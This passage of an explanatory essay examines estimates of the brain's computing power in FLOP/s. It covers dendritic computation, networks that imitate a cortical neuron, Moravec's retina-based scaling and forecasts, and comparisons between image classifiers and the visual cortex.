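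Carlsmith did not check Izhikevich's figures. The estimate in the last row is the weakest. An early version of the paper by Beniaguev and colleagues reported that their network ran about 2,000 times faster than the biophysical simulation, and Carlsmith multiplied the network's estimated number of operations by roughly 1,000. Running time also depends on the software and hardware, so the speedup is only a loose guide to the number of operations.

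The length of the time-step matters as much as the model. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that, with standard methods of calculation, large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only if the steps are very short. Carlsmith gives 0.001 milliseconds as an example. With steps that short, at 5 FLOP each, even this simple model would need 5×10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, more than the Hodgkin-Huxley model in the table. But Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps, and his networks of integrate-and-fire neurons can recognise digits and continue sequences of them, so those tasks, at least, don't seem to need such fine timing.

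Carlsmith allows 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for firing decisions and thinks the top of this range, a Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron, is probably more than the brain's tasks require. Dong Song, a neuroscientist he consulted, said the effects of the model's ion channels are highly redundant, so fewer equations could produce the same behaviour. Christiano couldn't think of a function that would require the model as a building block instead of something simpler. This is a reason to doubt that the brain needs these particular equations, but a neuron's overall response to its inputs could still be complicated.

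Simple models can predict a real neuron's spikes fairly well under some conditions. Naud and Gerstner reported in a 2012 review that such models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and 60% to 100% in fast-spiking inhibitory cells. In these experiments, researchers injected a fluctuating current directly into the cell body, so the models didn't have to predict what happens in the dendrites, where most of a neuron's inputs arrive.

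### What dendrites add

A point neuron gives the same response to a set of inputs wherever they arrive on the cell. In a real neuron, signals weaken and spread out as they travel along a dendrite, and inputs on the same branch can change each other's effects. Dendrites also contain voltage-sensitive channels and can produce their own spikes. Neuroscientists call this processing dendritic computation.

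Much of a neuron's computation depends on NMDA receptors, which are channels at excitatory synapses. The current through them depends on the voltage of the surrounding membrane as well as on the neurotransmitter, so a spike's effect at one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. NMDA currents also fade slowly, over about 70 milliseconds in the simulations by Beniaguev and colleagues, compared with 3 milliseconds for currents through AMPA receptors, which carry the faster excitatory signals.

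As a result, the order of inputs can matter. In 2010, Branco and colleagues found that activating synapses on a dendritic branch of a mouse neuron one after another towards the cell body had a different effect from activating them in the opposite order. Beniaguev and colleagues later reproduced this in a model with nine synapses. A point neuron with nine equal weights would respond identically to both orders.

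Researchers disagree about how much this matters in a working brain. Many of the experiments used slices of tissue, and some effects appear only when particular groups of synapses are active together. But Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that dendrites in living animals produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies did. They suggested that these spikes might account for most of the energy that brain tissue uses, which would be surprising if the spikes did little. However, some active channels may only compensate for the weakening of signals from distant synapses, which would make the cell behave more like a point neuron.

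Early models of dendrites suggested that a small correction might be enough. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues predicted the firing rates of a detailed pyramidal cell model with a two-layer network. The network explained 94% of the variance, compared with 82% for a single layer. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted a detailed model's voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear function. Neither result required predicting the exact timing of every spike.

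### The tree-structure argument

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Many models treat dendritic computation as a set of nonlinear operations, each applied to the sum of some of the neuron's inputs. Dendrites form a tree in which each junction merges at least two branches into one, so the number of these operations can't exceed the number of inputs. For example, a tree with 1,000 inputs has at most 999 junctions.

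Carlsmith works through an example with 1,000 inputs, charging one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear operation. A point neuron adds everything up and applies one nonlinear operation:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

Now divide the inputs among ten dendritic sub-units. Each adds up 100 inputs and applies a nonlinear operation, and the cell body does the same with the ten results:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

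The second neuron can respond to its inputs in more complicated ways with only 11% more computation. Each sub-unit adds 11 FLOP, so even with one sub-unit for every input, the increase would be 11,000 FLOP, about eleven times the original total. Without the tree structure, the total would keep growing with the number of sub-units, with no such limit. It would be 10,120 FLOP if each of the ten sub-units received all 1,000 inputs.

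Several of Carlsmith's experts found this kind of argument persuasive, although the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not. The argument assumes that each nonlinear operation takes little computation and that signals mostly flow towards the cell body. Spikes can also travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, which complicates the argument, although the branches still can't communicate freely with one another.

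A bigger problem is that the example charges for every input at every time-step, including those that receive no spike. The synapse estimate does not. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike per second, only one spike arrives per millisecond on average. A point neuron that updates every millisecond then needs one FLOP for the spike and ten for the nonlinear operation, or 11 in total. A neuron with 100 sub-units that all update every millisecond needs:

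1 + 100 × 10 + 100 + 10 = 1,111 FLOP

So the dendrites increase the computation needed about a hundredfold. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total rises from 1.1×10¹⁵ to 1.1×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is slightly above the top of Carlsmith's range for firing decisions. With ten sub-units, the total would be 1.2×10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

These totals could be too high. Ten FLOP is generous for a nonlinear operation, and using a ReLU instead would reduce the figure for 100 sub-units to about 2×10¹⁶. A program might also skip sub-units whose voltage has settled. In this example each sub-unit receives a spike only every 100 milliseconds on average, but the slow NMDA currents would keep many sub-units active for much of that time. The tree structure limits how much computation dendrites add to each update, but it doesn't limit the number of updates per second.

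### The network that imitated a neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues studied how large an artificial network must be to reproduce the behaviour of one cortical neuron. They began with a simple case, an integrate-and-fire neuron with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory synapses. Given the previous 80 milliseconds of input, a network with a single hidden unit predicted that neuron's spikes almost perfectly.

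They then used the detailed model by Hay and colleagues, which includes 12 types of ion channel, calcium spikes in the dendrites, and the effects of NMDA receptors. They sent random spikes to excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over the dendrites, varying the rates to produce a wide range of patterns. At each millisecond, the network had to predict from the preceding input whether the cell would fire and what the voltage in its cell body would be.

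Ordinary fully connected networks, in which each unit receives the outputs of the whole previous layer, did not fit well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a moving window of recent time-steps, did. It needed seven layers with 128 channels each, and it explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell's voltage. Its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.9911, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without.

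The network can have an AUC of 0.99 without reproducing 99% of the spikes without error, because spikes are rare and even a low rate of false alarms can produce many false spikes for each real one. If a cell fires once per second, a model that wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds produces about two false spikes for every real one.

When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a much smaller network was enough, with one hidden layer of 128 units and an AUC of 0.9913. The other active processes in the dendrites, including the calcium spikes, remained, so most of the difficulty seems to come from the NMDA receptors. Without them, synapses on the most distant branches also had almost no influence on whether the cell fired, so the network had fewer inputs to take into account.

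ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the authors' research centre in Jerusalem, describes the result as roughly 600 to 900 artificial point neurons for one cortical neuron. This makes the network sound smaller than it is, because each of its units has thousands of connections. Carlsmith counts the multiplications, each followed by an addition, that the network needs for one millisecond. The first layer covers 1,278 inputs over 35 time-steps, and each later layer takes the 128 outputs of the layer before it:

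First layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

Six later layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

The total is about 9 million, which he rounds to 10 million. At two FLOP each, repeated every millisecond, that is 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2×10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain, which is 20,000 times the top of his range for firing decisions.

Beniaguev and colleagues' network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the biophysical simulation, and they suggested using networks like it to make large brain simulations practical. They did not present it as evidence that neurons take a lot of computation to model. They warned that its size was only an upper bound on the complexity of the cell they simulated, because they had tried just two kinds of network and a much smaller one might do equally well. They released their data to help others find one.

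### Smaller networks for the same cell

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) models the same data with much smaller networks. A convolutional network has no running memory, so it must infer the cell's state from a long window of past inputs. The paper's model, the ELM neuron, instead has a small set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates the memory based on its current contents and the latest inputs. The ELM neuron reached an AUC of 0.991 with 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network.

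A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up groups of neighbouring synapses, as if each group were on the same branch. It needed only 8,104 parameters, and an even smaller version worked with 5,329. So simple addition was nearly enough within a branch. But the model performed worse when Spieler and colleagues scrambled the information about which synapses were neighbours.

Spieler and colleagues did not scale their model up to a whole brain. A rough calculation is possible if we assume that each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, as in the convolutional network:

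| Model | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2×10²¹ |
| ELM | 53,000 | 0.991 | 10¹⁹ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 1.6×10¹⁸ |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 10¹⁸ |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6×10¹⁷ |

A better design therefore cuts the original estimate by about three orders of magnitude. The new figures are still about ten times the top of Carlsmith's range for firing decisions. The simplest point neuron didn't come close to matching the cell, and adding a threshold that adapts to recent firing made no difference.

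The table also supports the tree-structure argument. Counted the same way, the Branch-ELM models take only four to six times as much computation as the integrate-and-fire neuron, which is less than the elevenfold increase the argument allows. Most of the remaining computation comes from updating everything each millisecond, and a program could avoid some of it. More than half of the parameters in the 8,104-parameter model only weight the inputs before adding them up, and those calculations could wait until a spike arrives. The other calculations would still need about 7×10¹⁷ FLOP/s if they ran every millisecond.

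All the totals in the table treat every neuron in the brain as a large layer 5 cell, but a model fitted to one type of cortical cell is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to model the brain's other neurons. If only the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex were as complex as a large layer 5 cell, simulating them with the 8,104-parameter model would take about 2.6×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The original cell also came from a rat. Human neurons could need larger networks, since they are bigger and have more synapses. Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that dendrites in human cortex produce spikes that take part in computation. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed comparing mouse and human cells by the size of the smallest adequate network, but we can't infer from one rat cell how large the difference would be.

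Every model in the table imitates a simulation of a neuron, and Druckmann doubted that such simulations necessarily capture what a real neuron does. This is hard to test because, as De Schutter pointed out, nobody can reliably measure how a living neuron responds to a specified pattern of input across all its synapses. A more faithful simulation might take a larger network to imitate. But the accuracy standard could also be too strict, since the network had to predict individual spikes to the millisecond. The target AUC of 0.991 for later models is about what the first successful network achieved, and isn't based on any measurement of how accurate a neuron has to be for the brain to do its work.

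### Could one neuron recognise a digit?

Beniaguev and colleagues concluded that a cortical neuron is a sophisticated computing device, and that networks of such neurons may be more powerful than they look. The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron doesn't establish this by itself. Carlsmith points out that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Learning can also change less in the neuron than in the network that imitates it, because, as Beniaguev and colleagues note, the neuron's synapses correspond to the weights in the first layer, while the weights in the later layers represent fixed properties of the cell.

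One proposed direct test is to teach a layer 5 neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as classifying handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought success would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models allow. Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could learn such a task.

Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, tried something similar with an artificial dendritic tree. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their model joins 1,024 input pixels in pairs, then joins the results in pairs, and so on until a single output remains. Each junction weights its two inputs, adds them and applies a simple nonlinear function. Because a neuron either fires or doesn't, they had the model distinguish only two digits, choosing the pair that was hardest for a linear classifier to tell apart.

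The tree was correct 92.2% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the linear classifier, which represented a point neuron. A fully connected network of about the same size reached 95.5%. Jones and Kording's model reached 96.4% when it used 32 copies of the tree, all receiving the same image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the single tree reached only 56% with two categories, where guessing would give 50%.

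This falls short of showing that a neuron can recognise digits. The full MNIST task has ten categories, and the researchers trained the tree with machine learning methods that a real neuron may be unable to carry out. Thirty-two copies of each input is also a lot, since an axon makes about four synapses on each neuron it contacts, according to a study they cite.

Their result is more useful as evidence about how much computation a neuron needs. The single tree has 2,047 parameters, about twice as many as it has inputs, so a neuron could gain a good deal of ability from its dendrites with far fewer parameters than the convolutional network's ten million.

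Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted argued that neurons do simple computations because they handle little information. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send out far fewer, which seems to leave little room for complicated processing. But a small input can require an enormous calculation. Finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took roughly 900 years of processor time. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers, and Carlsmith thinks there may be a good argument of this kind, but he found no way to derive a limit on FLOP/s from it.

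## Can the estimate be scaled up from a part that machines already imitate?

Estimates that count synapses or neurons depend on how much detail a model of each one needs, which nobody knows. The functional method avoids that question by starting from a machine that already does the work of some part of the brain, and dividing its computing power by the part's share of the whole:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s of the machine ÷ the part's share of the brain

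If a program needs 10¹¹ FLOP/s to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This calculation doesn't require knowing how neurons work, but it does require knowing what the part does, because the program has to do all of it. It also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation for its size as that part does.

### Moravec's retina

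Moravec came to this method while trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles using a television camera, as a student at Stanford in the 1970s. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, took several minutes to process each image. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) estimates how far the computer fell short of human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye takes in about ten images per second. Moravec judged the visual cortex thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations to each image, one after another. That makes 10,000 operations per second, each covering a million points. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced the gap to about 100,000 because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

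That calculation assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina. His better-known version, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina alone. The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of other neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to differences in brightness across one patch of the image or over time, and Moravec treated this as detecting an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so the retina's work comes to:

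1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second (100 million MIPS, or millions of instructions per second). An instruction isn't exactly a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The total comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, a tenth of what Izhikevich's simple neuron model requires. Moravec agreed that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He was thinking of very efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

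The scaling rule matters as much as the retina calculation. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that he first worked from the retina to the whole brain in the mid-1980s, for the book *Mind Children*. He scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10¹⁴. (Carlsmith credits the ratio of 100,000 to Moravec's work of 1988, but the sentence he quotes is in the 1998 paper.)

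Both ratios are uncertain. Moravec's 1998 paper puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would make the total 10¹². Leaving out the light-sensitive cells, which are most of the retina's neurons, brings the ratio closer to 10,000. For the volume ratio, Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Sarpeshkar gave it an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, or about 0.4 cubic centimetres. By Sarpeshkar's measurements, the brain is less than 4,000 times as large as the retina, and scaling by volume gives about 4×10¹².

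Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the brain differ in structure, and preferred to scale by number of neurons. Moravec replied that evolution can produce either many small neurons or fewer large ones with the same total energy and materials. Neither argument establishes which quantity computation scales with. Scaling by synapses gives the highest estimate. If the retina has about a billion synapses, as Sarpeshkar says, the brain has 100,000 to a million times as many, and the estimate for the brain is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The same figure for the retina can therefore give anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

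Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* gives the same total of almost 100 million MIPS but calls the scaling step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

### Chess and the forecast

Moravec checked his total against computer chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used specialised chips to process moves as fast as an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so their close match supported the estimate.

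But nobody had measured that efficiency. If it were a third, the same argument would give 10¹³ for the whole brain, and if it were a thousandth, 3×10¹⁵. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec adds that hardly anyone except Kasparov could reach a thirtieth, which makes the figure even harder to estimate. The brain also didn't evolve to play chess or do mental arithmetic, and the effort people put into such tasks is a poor guide to how much computation they need.

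Moravec had a broader reason to think that a lack of computing power held AI back. By his account, a computer with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could track patches of grey in a moving picture, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. Most AI researchers used computers that stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because falling hardware prices led to cheaper machines for more people instead of more powerful ones. When the power of their computers began to rise, the machines' abilities also improved.

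Moravec argued that a machine with human abilities would make economic sense only once it cost less than a human, perhaps when its "brain" cost $1,000. The speed of computers at a given price had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Extrapolating this trend, he concluded that cheap machines would have hardware adequate for humanlike robots in the 2020s.

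This was a good forecast about hardware. In 2020, at the start of the decade he named, a single V100 processor reached 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at ten times his target price. The comparison favours him somewhat, because a peak speed in FLOP/s is easier to reach than the same number of general-purpose instructions per second. It also tests only his extrapolation of prices, not his estimate of how much computing power the brain needs.

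Moravec's earlier forecasts were much less successful. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble a trillion operations per second, which was then his estimate for the whole brain, in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer with enough power in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to have enough power in 2020 or 2030. His estimate for the brain had risen only tenfold, while the price he thought anyone would pay had fallen from billions of dollars to $10,000. The lower price pushed the date back much more than the higher estimate did.

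### The method with other tasks

Merkle (1989), whose synapse count gave 10¹⁶ operations per second, also made an estimate from the retina in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*. He allowed 100 additions for each ganglion cell's calculation, much like Moravec, but assumed 100 calculations per second instead of ten, which gives 10¹⁰ additions per second for the retina. Estimates of the number of neurons in the brain ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹² at the time, so he took the brain to be 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, his method gives about 10¹³. Merkle noted the good agreement with Moravec, but he used Moravec's approach and cited his book for the details, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

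Merkle's two estimates differ by a factor of 100 to 10,000. If the retina has a billion synapses and each receives ten impulses per second, the rate Merkle assumed for the brain, then the retina performs 10¹⁰ synaptic operations per second. This matches his figure for the retina's additions per second. On these assumptions, the two approaches agree about the retina, and the whole gap comes from scaling up, because the brain he describes has a million times as many synapses as the retina but only 100 to 10,000 times as many neurons.

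Other estimates start from hearing and language. Kurzweil used the work of Lloyd Watts, who built software that simulates parts of the human auditory system. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler compared the brain with two deep-learning systems: Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribes spoken English and Mandarin about as accurately as people do, and Google's translation system, translating one sentence per second. Carlsmith collected these estimates without checking them.

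| Estimate | What the machine does | Operations per second | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle 1989 | the retina's calculations | 10¹⁰ | 1/10,000 to 1/100 | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Moravec 1998 | edge and motion detection | 10⁹ | 1/100,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil 2005 | locating sounds | 10¹¹ | 1/1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Drexler 2019 | transcribing speech | 10⁹ | more than 1/1,000 | 10¹² or less |
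| Drexler 2019 | translating text | 10¹¹ | 1/100 | 10¹³ |

The retina's share is a ratio of two measurable quantities, but the shares for speech and translation are judgements, because there is no clear boundary around the parts of the brain that serve those tasks. Drexler described his measure of this activity as informal. If transcribing speech takes a ten-thousandth of the brain's activity instead of a thousandth, his first estimate becomes 10¹³. The systems also have narrower abilities than the people they match. A human translator understands a text well enough to answer questions about it, and it isn't obvious whether that understanding should count towards the 1%. Language models can both translate and answer questions, so they allow a broader comparison.

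### What the retina does besides finding edges

Moravec's estimate of 10⁹ covers two functions of the retina, and neuroscientists have since catalogued many more. The retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, which makes up for the delay in its light-sensitive cells. When a regular series of flashes stops, some cells signal the missing flash. The retina also adapts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, although a spiking neuron can signal only about a hundredfold range. It helps suppress vision while the eyes jump between points.

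Some of these functions may take little computation. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture its adaptation to light, and he expected the computation as a whole to be within reach. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), he says that people with retinal implants are functionally blind. They can't read, or even tell letters apart unless a letter fills their view. He attributes this to the electrodes, which stimulate many nerve fibres at once, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. He says people in the field generally agree that with a proper connection to each fibre, they could compute signals that would let the brain see. Nobody has tested this informed opinion on a person's sight, because there is no working implant.

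The best direct evidence comes from neural networks trained to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. These responses are harder to predict than responses to the spots and bars used in older experiments. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues published a three-layer convolutional network for salamander cells. Its predictions correlated with the recorded responses at above 0.7, compared with about 0.8 between the retina's own responses to repeats of the same scene. In 2017, Batty and colleagues trained a two-layer recurrent network, which carries information from one time-step to the next, on recordings from primates. It captured about 80% of the variance that a model could explain.

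Both networks take far more computation than Moravec estimated. The convolutional network needs about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second. Most of that is in the first layer, which processes the image and doesn't have to be rerun for each additional cell. If the 5 to 15 cells recorded in a typical experiment share that layer, each needs about 2×10⁹ FLOP/s. If 2,500 cells share it, one for each point in the input image, each needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses the lower figure, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million ganglion cells. The higher figure would give 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

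For the recurrent network, he estimates the operations from its size. The first layer connects 50 units to an image patch of 31 by 31 points and to their own previous values, and the second layer has another 50 units:

(31 × 31 + 50) × 50 + (50 + 50) × 50 ≈ 56,000 multiplications and additions

Counting each multiplication and addition separately gives about 10⁵ FLOP every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how the network would scale to more cells and attributed all of its computation to a single cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina. Since Batty and colleagues designed the network to be shared by several cells, this estimate probably counts some of the computation many times.

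The table shows what happens when he scales each figure for the retina up to the brain.

| Scaled by | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec (10⁹) | Convolutional network (10¹³) | Recurrent network (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Energy use | 4×10³ | 4×10¹² | 4×10¹⁶ | 4×10¹⁷ |
| Volume or weight | 4×10³ to 10⁵ | 4×10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4×10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4×10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
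| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

Nearly all the totals from the networks lie at or above 10¹⁶, and most exceed 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. These totals could even be too low, because the networks take small black-and-white images, learn from a narrow range of scenes, and don't adapt to changing light. The networks also predict each cell separately, although the brain may use the correlations between cells.

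There are stronger reasons to think the networks use more computation than necessary. Their designers chose the architecture and input size to get good predictions, and nobody had established how small a network could be and still predict well. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture, compared with 2,500 points for the convolutional retina model. At ten pictures per second, the classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half as much as the retina model. Part of the difference arises because the retina model runs faster, at about 100 steps per second. Adjusted for speed, it still uses roughly twelve times as much computation per input value as the classifier, which detects edges as a step towards recognising objects.

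Another difference is that the networks have to predict when particular cells fire, while Moravec's programs only had to find edges and movements. Carlsmith was surprised that the two approaches could differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Barak Pearlmutter expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate, and it seems unlikely that the functions Moravec left out account for such a large difference.

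After a network imitated a single cortical neuron, a better design matched its accuracy with about a thousandth of the computation. The same saving for the retinal networks would lower the totals from between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, though the retinal networks may not allow it. Carlsmith counts them as weak evidence for a requirement above his range.

### Is the rest of the brain like the retina?

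Even a perfect estimate for the retina would leave open whether it can be scaled up to the whole brain. In his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*, Moravec admits that most of the brain remains mysterious but supposes that its neurons do about as much computation as those of the visual system. Elsewhere he argued that the retina may do more computation than average, because vision is so important to survival that evolution has strongly favored improvements to it. Drexler similarly assumed that the brain as a whole is less active per unit of volume than a working retina. If so, scaling up from the retina gives too high a total.

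The retina is unusual in ways that could also make the total too low. It learns less than the rest of the brain. Signals run through it mostly in one direction, while the cortex has more connections and many more loops. The retina also has to be flat and transparent enough for light to pass through. Its cells process signals in their dendrites, but much of the evidence for complicated dendritic computation comes from the large pyramidal cells of the cortex.

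None of these differences directly implies more computation per neuron or per synapse. Learning is the most worrying difference, because neither Moravec's programs nor the retinal networks learn while they run. Several retina specialists were still fairly sympathetic to scaling up. Meister didn't think the retina was particularly simple compared with other circuits, since it probably has about a hundred cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter.

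### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

A sample from the cortex would be more representative. Carlsmith, following a suggestion by Amodei, compared the visual cortex with programs that classify photographs. EfficientNet-B2 sorts pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories, and its first five guesses include the right answer 95% of the time. At least one person who took the same test scored 94.9%. The program uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so the program would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their pace.

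Two more numbers turn this into an estimate for the brain. One is the fraction of the brain's capacity that goes into recognising objects in this way. The other is how much more computation a program would need to do it as well as a person really does. The calculation is then:

10¹⁰ FLOP/s × increase needed for human-level performance ÷ fraction of the brain

| Share of the visual cortex | Share of the brain, by neurons | Increase | FLOP/s for the brain |
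|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| 0.3% (1% of the primary visual cortex) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3×10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |

These results cover much the same range as the synapse count, but the agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith had to guess both numbers. The tenfold increase allows for the eye's finer resolution. The hundredfold increase roughly matches the computing power needed to run BiT-L, a larger classifier that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he more or less made up the last factor of ten.

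The increase could be larger, because ImageNet scores overstate what the programs can do. Barbu and colleagues found in 2019 that performance fell by 40 to 45% on photographs chosen to avoid the usual angles and backgrounds, although BiT-L later recovered a good part of the loss. Changes to a picture that people hardly notice can make a classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. People can also recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, as well as individual objects such as a particular mug. The estimate also depends on the task chosen. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in a picture, uses 300 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from EfficientDet-D7 would raise every figure in the table by two or three orders of magnitude, unless finding objects also takes a larger share of the brain.

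The fraction of the visual cortex that recognises objects is even harder to estimate, because researchers don't agree on what the region does. In mice, the same neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond both to pictures and to the animal's own movements. Their responses to identical pictures also change with where the mouse thinks it is in a maze. In people, the area can fill in missing parts of an apparent movement. Kate Storrs, a vision researcher, told Carlsmith that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny part of what the visual system can do.

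Recordings offer one rough way to measure the fraction. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys in 2019. In only about half of them did the picture account for more than 15% of the variation in firing, and in those it accounted for about 28% on average. A network trained to classify images could predict about half of that. Multiplying the three gives:

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 ≈ 7%

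If 7% of the area's capacity were used for tasks like the classifier's, the figures in the last row of the table, which assume 1%, would fall by a factor of seven. But variation in firing isn't the same as computing capacity, and a network can predict a neuron's activity without performing the neuron's function. Carlsmith compares the whole exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question to which even "at least a millionth" may not be a meaningful answer.

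He still takes it as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low. A total well above 10¹⁷ would mean that EfficientNet-B2 performs only about a thousandth of the computation needed to do what 1% of the primary visual cortex does, which he finds hard to believe. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely classifiers resemble the visual cortex. In favour of a resemblance, both contain units that respond to edges and curves, and in 2014 networks trained on objects gave the best predictions then available for a late stage of the monkey visual system, explaining about half of the explainable variance.

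More recent work is less encouraging for the comparison. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* cites a finding that first training networks on other vision tasks brought little benefit, and that the resulting networks might not capture the order in which the cortex processes an image. The best model for mice at the time was trained directly on recordings of neurons.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, took that approach much further. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice watching videos. They trained the core of a network on more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice. To model a new mouse, they kept this core fixed and fitted only the parts that handle the animal's viewpoint, its running and pupil size, and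 the link to each recorded neuron. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the median correlation between predicted and recorded activity was above 0.65, after a correction for noise that would give a perfect model a score of 1. A model trained from scratch needed more than an hour of data to reach that level. The models also predicted responses to moving dots and drifting stripes, although their training had included only natural videos.

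These accuracy scores don't yield a figure in FLOP/s for the mouse's visual cortex, let alone for a human brain. A score of 0.65 means the network explains only about 42% of the explainable variance, and a more accurate model might need a larger network. But the existing network might also be larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to having more data, so we can't infer from the accuracy how much computation the task requires. Dividing the network's operations by the number of neurons wouldn't help either, because thousands of neurons share one core and the computation per neuron would fall as researchers recorded more of them. To make an estimate, we would need to find the smallest network that keeps a given accuracy, and have some reason to think that this accuracy is enough for the mouse to see.

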